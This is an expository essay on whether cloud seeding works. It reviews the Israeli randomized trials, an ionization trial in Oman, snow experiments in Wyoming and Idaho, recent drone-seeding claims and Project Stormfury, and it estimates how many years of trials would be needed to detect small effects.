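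Desert dust could explain the results even if seeding works in dust-free air. Dust grains can start ice crystals themselves, so silver iodide would add little when dust is present. Rosenfeld and Farbstein (1992), in *Possible influence of desert dust on seedability of clouds in Israel*, sorted the northern days of Israel 2 by whether there was a dust haze. They found that seeding increased rain by 26% on the 202 dust-free days and had no effect on the 182 dusty days.

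This split is weak evidence because analysts chose it afterwards and had others available, such as the temperature of the cloud tops. A rough estimate from the p-value of the whole trial is that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. In the theory's favour, seeding in the south also looked about 16% better on dust-free days in both Israel 2 and Israel 3.

### Routine seeding, 1975 to 2013

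Israel 3 tested seeding in the south from 1975 to 1995 and showed no benefit. In the north, crews were seeding most of the suitable storms, so analysts no longer had a random set of unseeded storms for comparison. Nirel and Rosenfeld (1995), in *Estimation of the effect of operational seeding on rain amounts in Israel*, used the historical relation between rain in the target and control areas to predict how much rain the target would have received without seeding. This method works only if the relation stays the same for decades, which they argued it did. They estimated that seeding increased rain by 6% to 11% in the years up to 1990. By 2002 another team had found no gain, and Levin and colleagues, using rainfall records from 1949 to 2007, got a double ratio of 1.00, which indicates no effect.

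Amir Givati and Daniel Rosenfeld, two defenders of seeding, proposed that it still worked but that air pollution was suppressing rain over the hills by an equal amount. Alpert, Halfon and Levin (2008) re-examined the rainfall data in *Does air pollution really suppress precipitation in Israel?* and disagreed, mainly because they thought the result depended on the choice of rain gauges. Givati and Rosenfeld (2009) replied in *Comments on "Does air pollution really suppress precipitation in Israel?"* that an objective choice of gauges gave the original result again. Levin and colleagues also objected that the north's advantage disappeared within about three years of the end of Israel 2, too suddenly for a slow rise in pollution to explain.

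A new randomized trial could avoid this objection, because seeded and unseeded days in the same winter have similar pollution. If seeding were making up for rain lost to pollution, the seeded days would still be wetter.

### Israel 4

By then the Israel Water Authority also needed to know how seeding compared with desalination plants, which Israel had been building since 2006. Scientists first checked parts of the mechanism. They found extra silver in rainwater from the target area, and on 27 research flights they found clouds with plenty of supercooled water.

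Israel 4 began in December 2013 in the hills around Lake Kinneret (the Sea of Galilee), using aircraft and 16 ground generators. When a day met the weather criteria, staff had to commit to including it in the experiment before they opened a sealed envelope that told them whether to seed.

Benjamini and colleagues' main innovation was to use a weather model's forecast of rain in the target area as the control variate, instead of rain on the coast. The model took no account of seeding. On unseeded days, its forecast had a correlation of 0.85 with actual rainfall, compared with 0.65 for coastal rain. The forecast was about 12% too low on average, but this did not matter because the error was the same on seeded and unseeded days. Using the forecast also removed the need to choose control gauges, a choice that had caused much of the trouble over Israel 2.

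After seven winters and 206 experimental units (a unit was one rainy day, or two if the clouds arrived late), the estimated increase in rainfall was 1.8%, with a p-value of 0.40. The 95% interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −11% to +16%. The team calculated that an eighth winter had almost no chance of producing a significant result, even if seeding increased rainfall by 25%. The Water Authority ended the trial a year early and also stopped routine seeding. Givati and Rosenfeld are co-authors of the paper.

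This was a sensible decision about water, but it left much of the scientific question open. The 13% gain from Israel 2 lies inside the interval. If the errors follow a bell curve, the result is about three times as likely under no effect as under a 13% gain, which is moderate evidence against the old figure. It is only about 1.07 times as likely under no effect as under a 5% gain, so seven years of work barely helped to distinguish those two possibilities.

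### How long it would take to detect 5%

The planners of Israel 4 had calculated that they needed about 300 units for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 20%. Because these effects are ratios, the sample-size formula applies to their logarithms, and going from 20% to 5% multiplies the number of cases by:

**(ln 1.20 / ln 1.05)² ≈ 14**

Detecting a gain of 5% would therefore take about 4,200 units. The planners expected 35 to 40 a year, so the trial would last 105 to 120 years. The actual number ranged from 16 to 46 a year because of the weather and a month in which the seeding plane was out of service.

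The trial was more precise than planned, perhaps partly because the team switched to a better forecasting model. Its standard error was 0.07, and at that precision detecting a 5% effect would take about 2,600 units. The table multiplies this figure by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the control variate and the rain. Each region supplies 37.5 units a year.

| Control variate | r | Units to detect 5% | Years, one region | Years, ten independent regions |
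|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on the coast | 0.65 | 5,450 | 145 | 15 |
| Forecast used in Israel 4 | 0.85 | 2,620 | 70 | 7 |
| Better forecast | 0.95 | 920 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Near-perfect forecast | 0.99 | 190 | 5 | 0.5 |

Replacing the coastal gauges with a forecast saves about 75 years, and raising the correlation to 0.95 would save another 45. These are large savings from better prediction, and they require no new physics. Measurement error in the gauges may make the correlation in the last row unattainable.

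Ten independent regions would help as much as a very good forecast, but Israel doesn't have them because one winter storm often crosses the whole country. A team would have to find similar clouds in other countries and persuade those governments to leave half of their suitable storms unseeded. The effect of seeding might also differ from place to place. If so, ten regions would give a good estimate of the average effect but a poor estimate for each region.

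A cleverer team could also try to make the effect larger. Benjamini and colleagues note that a plane takes time to fly up and down its line, so it reaches only a small fraction of the clouds. If better seeding doubled the average effect, the trial would need about a quarter as many units. Israel 4 also left out days with little forecast rain, because the extra water would have been worth less than the flights cost. Studies of cloud physics suggest, however, that seeding works best in clouds that rain inefficiently. A trial meant only to test whether seeding can work might instead have left out days with heavy forecast rain.

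### What a perfect reasoner could have known in 1976

By 1976, records existed for Israel 1 and both halves of Israel 2. An analyst who applied the crossover formula to both trials, treated them as equally precise, and worked back from the p-value of Israel 1 would have estimated a combined gain of about 7%, with a 95% interval from roughly −1% to +16%. Data from rain gauges in neighbouring countries would have lowered the estimate further. According to Levin and colleagues, analysts reported as early as 1973 that the apparent effect of Israel 1 extended into Jordan, far beyond the target.

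A perfect reasoner would therefore have seen in 1976 that nobody had yet shown that seeding worked. That argument didn't appear in print until the 1990s, and Israel didn't start another trial in the north until 2013. Better reasoning could have saved most of the 37 years between 1976 and that trial.

A superintelligent AI could not have determined the size of the effect. The interval from −1% to +16% includes effects small enough to make seeding a waste of money and effects large enough to make it a cheap source of water. Knowing more about each storm would have narrowed the interval somewhat. Using weather variables that explain 43% of the variation improves precision about as much as having 1.75 times as many days, equivalent to extending Israel 2 from 388 days to about 680. A modern weather model, run on the storms of 1969 to 1975, might do better still. The Israel 4 team ran its final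 model retroactively on the trial's early winters, though it had much better observations to start from than anyone collected in 1970. For Israel 1, even this kind of analysis may be impossible unless somebody can recover the daily rainfall data.

Even a perfect analysis of Israel 4 would provide little evidence on whether seeding increases rainfall by 5% or not at all. If the true increase is 5%, a trial of that size and precision multiplies the odds in favor of 5% by about 1.3 on average. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 would take about twelve such trials.

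### New statistics for old rain in Oman

A trial in Oman shows more directly what better analysis can recover from existing data. It tested *ionization*, in which a high-voltage wire on a mountain charges dust particles. The particles are supposed to rise into the clouds and make droplets merge more readily. *Nudging a Pseudo-Science Towards a Science* (Chambers, Beare and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that most scientists in the field think the electrical forces are too weak for this. One of the paper's authors worked for Australian Rain Technologies, a company with an interest in the method.

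The trial ran in the Hajar Mountains over six summers, from 2013 to 2018. It grew from two ionizers and 120 rain gauges to ten ionizers and 201 gauges. Half of the ionizers ran each day, on a random schedule the team had fixed before the season. Gauges downwind of a working ionizer counted as treated, and gauges downwind only of idle ones counted as controls. A single rainy day could therefore provide both treated and control readings, which was not possible in Israel 4. Rain fell downwind on 488 days and gave 4,168 usable readings. The team estimated natural rain from gauges upwind of the ionizers and from weather measurements.

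Chambers and colleagues chose their main analysis before they saw any rainfall data, and it gave a gain of 16.2%. In July 2026, Tho, Chambers and Welsh reanalysed the same readings in *Bias-Adjusted Attribution Estimation for Rainfall Enhancement Trials* and estimated a gain of 6.7% (95% interval 2.2% to 12.9%, p = 0.0026).

The difference comes from how the two methods correct for a bias. Most rainfall readings are small and a few are huge, so analysts model the logarithm of the rain and convert back to millimetres at the end, which introduces the bias. The older method corrected every reading by the same factor, including those from control gauges, and so attributed some extra rain to ionizers that were idle. Tho and colleagues calculate a separate correction for each reading, which leaves the control gauges unchanged. When they applied the older correction, they got 12.5%.

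Tho and colleagues also tested both methods on 500 simulated trials in which they knew the true effect. The older method overestimated it by about 8 percentage points on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 23% of the time. The new method was off by less than 1 point, and its intervals contained the true effect 96% of the time. This is good evidence for the new correction but no evidence for the rest of the model, because they generated the simulated rain from the same model they then fitted to it.

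Some doubts about the model remain. It uses only readings above zero, which could mislead if ionizers affect whether a gauge gets any rain, although earlier trials in Australia suggested that they don't. Two of the ten ionizers had negative estimates. Chambers and colleagues also reported a test that shuffled the operating schedule thousands of times, separately for each gauge reading. But in the real trial all the gauges on a given day shared one schedule, so the test probably made chance look like a less likely explanation than it was.

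The reanalysis cut the estimate by more than half without new rainfall data, so a capable AI could presumably have done it soon after the trial ended in 2018. How credible the remaining 6.7% is depends partly on how physically plausible the effect is. If errors are normally distributed, a p-value of 0.0026 can raise the odds of an effect at most about 50-fold. Someone who had given ionization a one in a hundred chance of working should now give it no more than about one in three. Much greater confidence would require a second trial, as it did for Israel 1, whose p-value of 0.009 had also looked convincing.

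## Snow experiments in Wyoming and Idaho

Researchers in the United States faced the same problem as the Israelis: the effect was small and hard to detect because the weather varied so much. After decades of trials, some of them began using radar and aircraft to follow silver iodide through single clouds instead of collecting data from more storms.

### The argument over proof

In *Critical Issues in Weather Modification Research* (2003), the US National Research Council concluded that there was still "no convincing scientific proof of the efficacy of intentional weather modification efforts". It accepted that seeding changes clouds, treated the clearing of cold fog as proven, and saw "strong suggestions" that seeding winter clouds over mountains had positive effects. But nobody could yet verify how much water reached the ground because of a change inside a cloud.

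The committee blamed a shortage of money as well as the noise. US support for research had fallen from $20 million a year in the late 1970s to less than $500,000, although at least 66 seeding programmes were running in ten states. The lack of proof had damaged the field's credibility, which led to cuts in the research that might have produced better evidence. Small budgets therefore explain some of the slow progress.

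The Weather Modification Association, whose members include professional cloud seeders, thought the standard was unfair. In *The Weather Modification Association's Response to the National Research Council's Report*, Boe, Bomar and colleagues (2004) objected that few claims about the atmosphere could pass a test that required randomized experiments, strong statistics, extensive physical measurements and replication. They thought the claim that humans are changing the climate would fail it too.

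An effect can be established without a randomized trial. Scientists can't run one on the Earth's climate, but they accept that greenhouse gases warm the planet, largely because they have measured the steps by which this happens and can calculate roughly how much warming those steps add up to. In 2004, nobody could do the equivalent calculation for how much snow cloud seeding adds to a mountain range.

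Some of that evidence did exist. Huggins (2009), in *Summary of Studies That Document the Effectiveness of Cloud Seeding*, criticizes the council's report for leaving out many studies of winter clouds. During one winter of an experiment in Montana's Bridger Range, aircraft found silver iodide moving toward the target area on every flight, and clouds with enough supercooled water contained far more ice where the particles were present. A randomized trial there suggested about 15% more snow on seeded days, and as much as 50% more on the colder ones. Singling out the colder days raises the same suspicion as singling out the dust-free days in Israel, but in Montana the measurements inside the clouds also suggested that seeding worked better in the cold.

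Three members of the council's committee and four people from the association met in May 2004 to compare their positions. Garstang, Bruintjes and colleagues (2005), in *Weather Modification*, report that the two sides still disagreed about the word "proof", which the council's side reserved for an understanding that gives "predictable, detectable, and verifiable results". They agreed much more about what to do next, and both wanted a randomized trial on winter mountain clouds, with modern instruments and computer models alongside it.

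### Six winters in Wyoming

Wyoming's legislature approved a five-year study in 2005. The researchers used two neighbouring mountain ranges, the Medicine Bow and the Sierra Madre, in a crossover design like that of Israel 1. They released silver iodide from generators on the ground.

The design called for 100 to 150 cases, assuming that seeding increased snowfall by 15% to 20%. According to SweetwaterNOW's *UW Scientists Contribute to Cloud Seeding Research*, the organisers expected to run 65 to 70 four-hour experiments each season, but the weather allowed only 25 to 30. The legislature twice paid for another two years. Breed, Weeks and colleagues (2015) report in *The Wyoming Winter Orographic Cloud Seeding Program (Wwmpp)* that the whole programme took nine years. The six seeding seasons from 2008 to 2013 gave 118 usable cases.

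The experiment included about as many cases as planned, but the measured increase was only 3%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Geerts and Rauber conclude that the true effect was probably much smaller than the planners had assumed, and that detecting it would have required more than 1,000 cases. At Wyoming's rate of about 20 cases a year, collecting that many would have taken over 50 years.

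Even this may be optimistic. By the scaling used for Israel 4, a design that needs 150 cases to detect a 15% gain needs about 1,200 to detect 5% and about 3,400 to detect 3%. If the true gain were exactly the measured 3%, the trial would have needed about 170 years to detect it.

The same arithmetic may help explain why people kept expecting 15%. In a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 15% gain, a result is significant only if the measured gain is above roughly 10%. If seeding really adds 5%, every significant result from such a trial will be at least twice the true gain. Researchers who remember the significant results and forget the others will then plan the next trial around an effect that is too large, and make the trial too small.

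A randomized trial in Australia's Snowy Mountains had a similar outcome. It covered 107 cases over five winters, and the gain was too small to be significant. In both places, wind also made it hard for gauges to measure snowfall accurately.

### Lines of snow over Idaho

*Physical evaluation* means judging an intervention by observing each step of its mechanism instead of comparing average outcomes. For winter cloud seeding, researchers check that enough particles reach suitable cloud and spread through it, that ice forms on them, and that the crystals grow and fall on the target. They can make these checks in a single storm if they have instruments in the right places.

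In early 2017, researchers studied cloud seeding in Idaho in an experiment called SNOWIE. It used an existing seeding programme run by Idaho Power, an electricity company that relies heavily on hydroelectric dams. An aircraft released silver iodide as it flew back and forth across the wind, which carried the particles towards the mountains. Downwind, a research aircraft with its own radar and particle probes sampled the air, while radars on the ground scanned the same area.

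The method worked because supercooled droplets are too small for weather radar to detect, while ice crystals give a strong echo once they have grown. In the three clearest cases, little natural snow was falling, so the radar picture was nearly blank until bright lines appeared downwind of the seeding aircraft, in a pattern that matched its path. The probes found growing ice crystals inside the lines, and the radar tracked the snow as it fell towards the mountains.

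Three cases would be far too few for Wyoming's method, but the three in Idaho are convincing. Each seeded line had unseeded cloud on both sides at the same moment, which is a much better control than another mountain range. Natural snow is also very unlikely to fall in a zigzag that matches a flight path. As with dry ice in stratus, the effect was far larger than the natural variation.

A team led by Katja Friedrich, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, later used the radar echoes to estimate how much snow had reached the ground. The estimates ranged from about 120,000 cubic metres of water from 20 minutes of seeding to about 340,000 from 24 minutes. Geerts and Rauber call even these figures somewhat uncertain, because the radars didn't scan everything and the conversion from echo to snowfall is approximate.

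### From three clouds to a whole winter

SNOWIE therefore showed that silver iodide can turn supercooled water into snow that reaches a mountain. A water manager needs to know how much snow a winter of seeding will add, and for several reasons, the three clear cases don't provide that figure.

SNOWIE covered 18 seeded cases. The effect of seeding was clear in three of them because almost no natural snow was falling. In many of the others, natural snow could have hidden the seeding lines. If seeding worked equally well every time, the average yield over all 18 cases would equal the average in the clear cases, but if it added nothing in the other 15, the overall average would be only a sixth of that. The radar pictures might look much the same either way. Seeding may have less effect in snowy clouds, since natural crystals may already be using up the droplets.

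The sum also has to include the storms that are too warm or too dry to seed. They add nothing to the gain but count towards the winter's total snowfall, so a 10% gain in snow from seeded storms is always a smaller percentage gain for the season. Some of the extra snow will also evaporate or be taken up by trees before it reaches a reservoir.

Simulations are supposed to fill these gaps. A team runs a weather model twice on the same storm, once with silver iodide and once without, and subtracts one result from the other. Because both runs contain the same natural weather, most of the noise that obscured the results of the Wyoming trial cancels out. *Synthesis of the Ensemble and Statistical Evaluation* (Rasmussen, Xue and Tessendorf, 2018) says that models good enough for this have "changed the math".

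They and their colleagues tried it on the Wyoming storms, using many versions of the model with different starting conditions and physics. *Evaluation of the Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project (WWMPP) using two approaches* (2018) gives an average precipitation gain of 5% in seeded storms, with the middle half of the estimates between 3% and 7%. Clouds suitable for seeding supplied only about 30% of the area's yearly precipitation, so the gain over a whole year was about 1.5%.

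The simulations may not have given the answer that would otherwise have taken half a century, because the range from 3% to 7% shows only how much the versions of the model disagreed, and they could all share the same mistake. Israel 4 compared seeded days with unseeded ones, so the bias in its forecasts did no harm, but the Wyoming simulations have no such protection. If the model makes silver iodide twice as effective as it really is, the estimated gain will be about double the true gain, and running the model more times won't correct the error.

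Finding such errors requires comparing the model with measured clouds. One simulation of a clear SNOWIE case reproduced both the area where the extra snow fell and the approximate amount. But the modellers first had to adjust the upstream wind until the model produced the right natural cloud, so the result was closer to a fit than a prediction. Geerts and Rauber expect errors in the starting weather to matter less over a whole season of storms, because they partly average out. Errors in the cloud physics would not average out. The most worrying variable is supercooled water, which models predict very differently from one another and researchers rarely measure.

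Checking a model in this way should still take far fewer storms than a randomized trial. A gauge gives one noisy total per storm, while aircraft and radar record where the particles went, how much liquid they encountered and how many crystals formed. Seeding can change some of these tenfold. Nobody has worked out how many storms would be enough. SNOWIE covered only one set of mountains in one winter, and clouds near a coast usually hold more supercooled water than clouds inland.

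A very capable AI could probably have sped up much of the work that followed SNOWIE. The flights were over within a winter, but the paper on the mechanism appeared in 2018, the estimates of water in 2020 and the simulation of a single case in 2022, when researchers were still analysing the storms with natural snow. Most of the five years after the flights presumably went on analysis, programming and writing. New flights over other mountains would have to wait for winter, but several teams could fly in the same winter if someone paid for them. According to the GAO, the US National Science Foundation gave SNOWIE nearly $3.5 million, less than Utah now budgets for cloud seeding every year.

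### The evidence since 2024

In its December 2024 review, the GAO accepts that the chain of events in winter cloud seeding is now reasonably well understood, but it is much less satisfied with estimates of how much extra water seeding produces. People it interviewed thought models might replace unseeded clouds as the comparison, but only after more research and validation. The national weather radar network has large gaps in the western states, partly because mountains block the beams, so most seeding programmes couldn't repeat SNOWIE's measurements with existing equipment.

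Another problem is that many operators evaluate their own work, and a good result helps them renew a contract. A researcher told the GAO that some operators may report only positive results. Idaho Power puts its average gain at about 10%, according to National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West’s Water Crisis?* (2026). That is twice the simulated figure for seeded storms in Wyoming. Both figures could be right, because the company seeds over different mountains and from aircraft as well as from the ground.

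Rainmaker, a company founded in 2023 that seeds clouds from drones, has made the boldest recent claims. Its crews fly distinctive patterns and then look for the same patterns in radar and satellite images, much as the SNOWIE team did. KSL's *Rainmaker touts proof that cloud seeding delivers results* reports that the company counted 82 "unambiguous" signatures from last winter. Rainmaker says its seeding in Utah and Oregon produced 143 million gallons of water, or about 540,000 cubic metres. SNOWIE produced more than half that amount in its best 24 minutes. The count of signatures would also be easier to interpret alongside the number of flights that left none.

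Rainmaker's *Research Report* describes at least seven holes that the company's drones made in clouds over Oregon. A hole is good evidence that droplets turned to ice and fell out of the cloud, but the crystals may evaporate on the way down, so it is poor evidence of how much water reached the ground.

Rainmaker then tested its drones on Alaska's Kenai Peninsula in the summer of 2026. Its *Validation Report* (2026) describes seven missions that released about 374 grams of silver iodide in about three hours on 23 August (Universal Time). The company identified seven signatures on radar and estimated that they represented 45 to 65 acre-feet of extra precipitation (roughly 55,000 to 80,000 cubic metres). According to Rainmaker's shorter announcement, that range covers only the middle half of its calculations. The mean was 57.6 acre-feet. Graham (2026), in *A California cloud-seeding company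 created rain near Homer — and an uproar*, compares the total to a hundredth of an inch of rain over 100 square miles.

Rainmaker's method resembles the one Friedrich's team used, but the conditions were harder. Natural rain was falling, though weakening, so the company had to separate its own contribution from that rain. Its instruments detected supercooled water only occasionally. The report also gives a relative humidity of about 83% where the drones released the particles, at around −10 °C. Weather balloons normally report humidity relative to liquid water, and at that temperature ice needs about 91% on that scale to grow. The sensor may have read too low, or the balloon may have missed the wettest air, but the figure counts against a claim that crystals grew there.

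Friedrich told National Geographic that she sees promise in seeding from drones but is sceptical of the numbers Rainmaker has published. On SNOWIE, she said scientists can make snow and measure it, but "the amount is not as much as we hoped for". She worries that the water crisis is leading people to oversell cloud seeding.

Better measurements downwind would help settle the question. In the experiment described in *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth*, a drone released silver iodide while two cloud radars monitored the cloud for any effect. A holographic camera on a tethered balloon recorded the cloud's droplets and crystals directly, which lets researchers check their interpretation of the radar echoes.

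Rainmaker could also test its signatures cheaply by tossing a coin before each flight to decide whether the drone carries real flares or identical ones without silver iodide. Outside analysts would then try to pick out the seeded flights from the radar images alone. If they got ten out of ten right, it would be unlikely to be luck, since guessing succeeds only once in 1,024 attempts. The dummy flights would also address an old doubt about seeding from aircraft, which is that propellers can chill the air enough to make ice by themselves. Geerts and Rauber raise this doubt about the flights of the 1940s.

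At the pace of the Alaskan missions, such a test might need only a few days of suitable weather. The company would have to hold it somewhere else, because it plans no Alaskan test next summer, and many people around Homer, the nearest town, objected to the last one. The company would still need a winter's measurements and a tested model of what would have fallen without seeding to find out how much water a winter of seeding adds.

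## Seeding hurricanes in Project Stormfury

Radar could pick out the seeded snow over Idaho because it fell in zigzags, which natural snow doesn't do. The effects of seeding were harder to identify in Project Stormfury, in which the US Navy and the government's weather scientists tried to weaken hurricanes with silver iodide from 1962 to 1983. (The scientists' agency, ESSA, became part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, or NOAA, in 1970.) Strong hurricanes often go through the change they were trying to cause without being seeded, and few storms were suitable for a test. Researchers eventually learned whether the seeding had worked by studying unseeded hurricanes.

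### How seeding was supposed to work

A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the *eyewall*, the ring of tall thunderclouds around its calm centre. In 1961 the meteorologist Robert Simpson proposed freezing the supercooled water in those clouds. Water gives off heat as it freezes, and Simpson calculated that warming the right part of the storm by 1 or 2 °C would cause a 10% to 15% reduction in the pressure differences that drive the wind. He expected wind speed to fall by about as much. Even a 10% drop would have been worthwhile, because damage rises steeply with wind speed.

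In 1968 Stanley Rosenthal's computer model of a hurricane suggested that the extra heat would work best just outside the ring of strongest wind, so crews began their seeding runs about three miles farther out. A bigger problem was the amount of heat the model needed. In the U.S. Navy and NOAA's *Project STORMFURY* (1971), the project's director, Cecil Gentry, and his colleague Harry Hawkins estimated that freezing would supply only a tenth to a hundredth of it. Freezing one gram of water in each kilogram of air warms the air by about a third of a degree. The simulated seeding added enough heat to warm the air by 4 °C an hour for ten hours, which would require freezing about 12 grams of new water per kilogram of air every hour.

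Gentry and Hawkins therefore proposed that freezing was only a trigger. It would make the shorter clouds outside the eyewall grow taller, and more water vapour would condense in them, which releases far more heat than freezing does. Air spiralling towards the centre would rise through these clouds instead of reaching the old eyewall, and a new, wider eyewall would take over. The peak wind would drop, as a spinning skater slows down by stretching out their arms. Without friction, the speed of inflowing air is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance from the centre, so moving the ring of strongest wind from 20 to 24 kilometres out would cut the peak wind speed by about 17%. Friction with the sea makes the real reduction smaller.

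This version was better physics than the first. But Gentry and Hawkins had developed it partly to explain the project's best results, so those results couldn't also be used to test it.

### Hurricane Debbie

NOAA counts eight days of seeding in four hurricanes, with winds falling by 10% to 30% on four of the days.

| Hurricane | Day | Where the silver iodide went | Change in peak wind |
|---|---|---|---|
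| Esther | 16 September 1961 | Eyewall | −10% |
| Esther | 17 September 1961 | Apparently the clear air of the eye | None |
| Beulah | 23 August 1963 | Air with almost no cloud | None |
| Beulah | 24 August 1963 | Eyewall | −14% |
| Debbie | 18 August 1969 | Eyewall, five times | −31% |
| Debbie | 20 August 1969 | Eyewall, five times | −15% |
| Ginger | Two days in September 1971 | Rain clouds far from the centre | No comparable fall |

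The team blamed the failures on poor seeding or unsuitable storms. This is plausible for Esther and Beulah, since the wind held steady on the two days when the silver iodide missed the clouds. If seeding had no effect, there would be a one in fifteen chance that the two misses matched the two smallest of the six wind changes. But the researchers wrote the reports describing the misses after they knew how the winds had changed.

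Debbie was the most thorough test. On 18 August, 13 aircraft flew to the storm, about 650 nautical miles from their base in Puerto Rico. Five Navy jets, two hours apart, each dropped 208 canisters of burning silver iodide in a line outwards from the eyewall, while other aircraft crossed the storm to measure it. *The Hurricane Modification Project* (Gentry, 1970) reports that the strongest wind at 12,000 feet fell from 98 knots before the first seeding to 68 knots five hours after the last. Debbie regained its strength on the 19th. The crews seeded it again on the 20th, and the wind fell from 99 knots to 84.

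Gentry considered it well established that Debbie weakened on both days, but said nobody knew whether seeding was the cause. On the first day, the central pressure rose at a rate he found in only 9% of 502 similar periods in other storms, but falls in wind speed like the second day's were fairly common. He thought the results suggested success strongly enough that repeating the experiment was urgent. The project's advisory panel included Edward Lorenz, known for showing how small errors ruin long weather forecasts. The panel pointed out that unseeded hurricanes had weakened and recovered in much the same way, and warned against starting routine seeding.

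Radar gave some further support to the view that seeding worked. On the 18th, the clear area inside the eye suddenly grew by between 50% and threefold about 75 minutes after several of the seedings. On the 20th it mostly didn't, but the oval eye turned more slowly within ten minutes of each seeding and sped up again later. Changes that track the timing of the seedings are hard to explain as ordinary weakening. But the pattern differed between the two days, and the analysts might have found one in many other features of the storm.

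In U.S. Navy and ESSA's *Project Stormfury* (1970), Robert Sheets of the project's hurricane laboratory estimated how much the Debbie results should change a sceptic's mind. He compared the hypothesis that seeding lowers the peak wind by 10% on average with the hypothesis that it has no effect. Both assumed that natural changes in peak wind over 12 hours have a spread of 12 percentage points. By his calculation, someone who had given the first hypothesis a 10% chance before Debbie should give it 56% afterward.

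That figure is too high, for two reasons. Sheets had estimated the natural changes in wind from pressure readings, but for Debbie he used winds that aircraft had measured directly. Judged by pressure, the first day was less remarkable. On his bell curve, a change that happens 9% of the time is a fall of about 16%, and using 16% instead of 30% lowers the sceptic's probability to about one in three.

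The other, worse problem is that Sheets's background figures came from hurricanes of every kind, while the project chose intense storms with well-formed eyes. If such storms tend to lose 10% of their peak wind in half a day without seeding, both hypotheses would predict the same result for Debbie, and the two days of seeding would provide no evidence for either.

Repeating the experiment in the same way would not have exposed this mistake. Even if seeding did nothing, ten more seeded days would typically have multiplied the calculated odds that it worked by about 32. Only comparing seeded storms with similar unseeded ones could have corrected the error.

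### Two suitable storms a year

The project never repeated the Debbie experiment, mainly because too few storms were eligible. Under the rules of 1967, crews could seed a hurricane only if it had at most a 10% chance of coming within 50 miles of a populated coast in the next 24 hours. This gave the storm time to return to its natural state before it reached anyone. It also kept the data free of the changes that land causes in a hurricane's structure.

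The caution had a political history. In 1947 an earlier government programme dropped dry ice into a hurricane heading out to sea. The storm turned back and struck Savannah, Georgia. According to Senesac's *Almost Science Fiction*, many people blamed the seeding, and the episode delayed such research by more than a decade. An official who reviewed the rules after Debbie advised keeping the 10% limit because it "appears advantageous politically until we really understand the effects".

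The concern was reasonable because, in the model, seeding lowered the peak wind but raised the total energy of the hurricane's winds by about 20%. The advisory panel warned that this might significantly increase the flood of seawater that a storm pushes ashore.

The same review found 34 hurricanes that would have met the rules in the 16 seasons from 1954 to 1969, or about two a year, with none in 1967 or 1968. Not all of these were usable. Inga, for example, qualified in 1969 but was weak and had a poorly formed eyewall. The project seeded two of the 13 hurricanes on the list from 1962 onwards.

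Cutting the safety margin from 24 hours to 18 would have added only eight eligible storms in 16 years, and lengthening the season would have added only three. The project adopted the 18-hour rule for 1970, but no eligible hurricane came that year. In 1971 crews seeded Hurricane Ginger, but Resources' *hurricane modification* describes them treating rain clouds 70 to 100 miles from the centre, which was a different experiment. The western Pacific offered more than six opportunities in a three-month season, and the advisory panel urged the government to arrange the funding, logistics and diplomacy for a move there in 1972, but the project never seeded a typhoon.

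A proper trial would have needed far more storms than this. The sample-size formula gives about 36 cases, half of them unseeded, to detect a 10% effect against a spread of 12%. At two hurricanes a year, collecting them would have taken about 17 years, if every eligible storm had yielded one usable case. Senesac writes that the project would have needed several hundred experiments, which is consistent with a true effect of 3% or 4%. Three hundred cases would have taken about 140 years in the Atlantic and 50 in the Pacific. Any test of the newer idea of steering cyclones with small, computed disturbances would face a similar wait.

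Gentry and Hawkins nevertheless wrote that, however good the models and cloud measurements became, "the final answer will have to come from experiments on real storms."

### What unseeded hurricanes showed

They were wrong about that. In the 1970s the project turned from changing hurricanes to observing them. In 1982 Hugh Willoughby and two colleagues published a study based on research flights into three very intense hurricanes, Anita, David and Allen. NOAA's *35th anniversary of the publication first documenting the eyewall cycle* describes their finding that a second ring of thunderclouds, with its own peak in wind speed, often forms around the eyewall of an intense storm. The outer ring contracts and cuts off the inner ring's supply of moisture and energy until the inner ring dissipates and the outer one replaces it.

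This process is called *eyewall replacement*. The peak wind usually drops during it and recovers as the new eyewall tightens. Seeding was supposed to produce the same sequence, a wider eyewall followed by weaker winds, so a natural replacement during an experiment would look like successful seeding.

Debbie fits this description well. When the aircraft returned on 20 August, the storm had two eyewalls, about 10 and 20 nautical miles from the centre. The inner peak in wind began to weaken after the second seeding, and the outer one began to weaken only after the last. By then, according to NOAA's *50th Anniversary of Hurricane Debbie seeding*, the inner eyewall had nearly disappeared. Gentry had thought the second day's result was more impressive than the 15% fall in wind speed suggested, because the crews had seeded outside the inner ring, yet it had weakened first. But a natural eyewall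 replacement would have produced the same pattern. The weakening on the 18th is harder to explain this way because Debbie had only one eyewall that day, though its winds could have weakened naturally for other reasons.

The flights also undermined the proposed mechanism by showing that hurricane clouds contain plenty of natural ice and very little supercooled water, which left silver iodide almost nothing to freeze. Willoughby and three colleagues, including Rosenthal, whose model had guided the seeding, described both findings in a 1985 review of the project. NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* calls the review a landmark.

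Observation worked where the trial had failed, partly because the safety rules applied only to seeding, so researchers could fly instruments into any hurricane within range, including one about to hit a city. They also no longer had to detect a 10% change against a 12% spread. A cloud that is mostly ice looks very different from one full of supercooled water, and a few storms are enough to show which kind is typical.

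Seeding was also easier to rule out than it would have been to confirm. It could work only if every step of the mechanism did, so finding almost no supercooled water was enough to rule it out. If the flights had found plenty, researchers would still have had to wait for suitable hurricanes and seed them to learn whether their winds fell. Stormfury therefore supports the view that good reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed, most clearly when the idea being tested is wrong.

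### How much sooner the answer could have come

Before Debbie, researchers could have calculated from the heat requirement in Rosenthal's model that freezing would release far too little. That would have ruled out the original mechanism, but not the later idea that freezing acts as a trigger.

Evidence for the rival explanation of Debbie also already existed. Two meteorologists had described a double eyewall in Hurricane Donna in a 1961 paper, before Stormfury began, and by 1970 the project's own staff called the pattern "not uncommon". They had films from a coastal radar that followed Hurricane Carla, which had two eyewalls, for 40 hours, and their laboratory held 14 years of flight records. A very good reasoner with this material would probably have suspected by 1969 that one eyewall can replace another, and might have shown it about ten years before Willoughby's team did. It would have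 been harder to establish how often this happens, because few of those flights had followed one intense storm for long enough.

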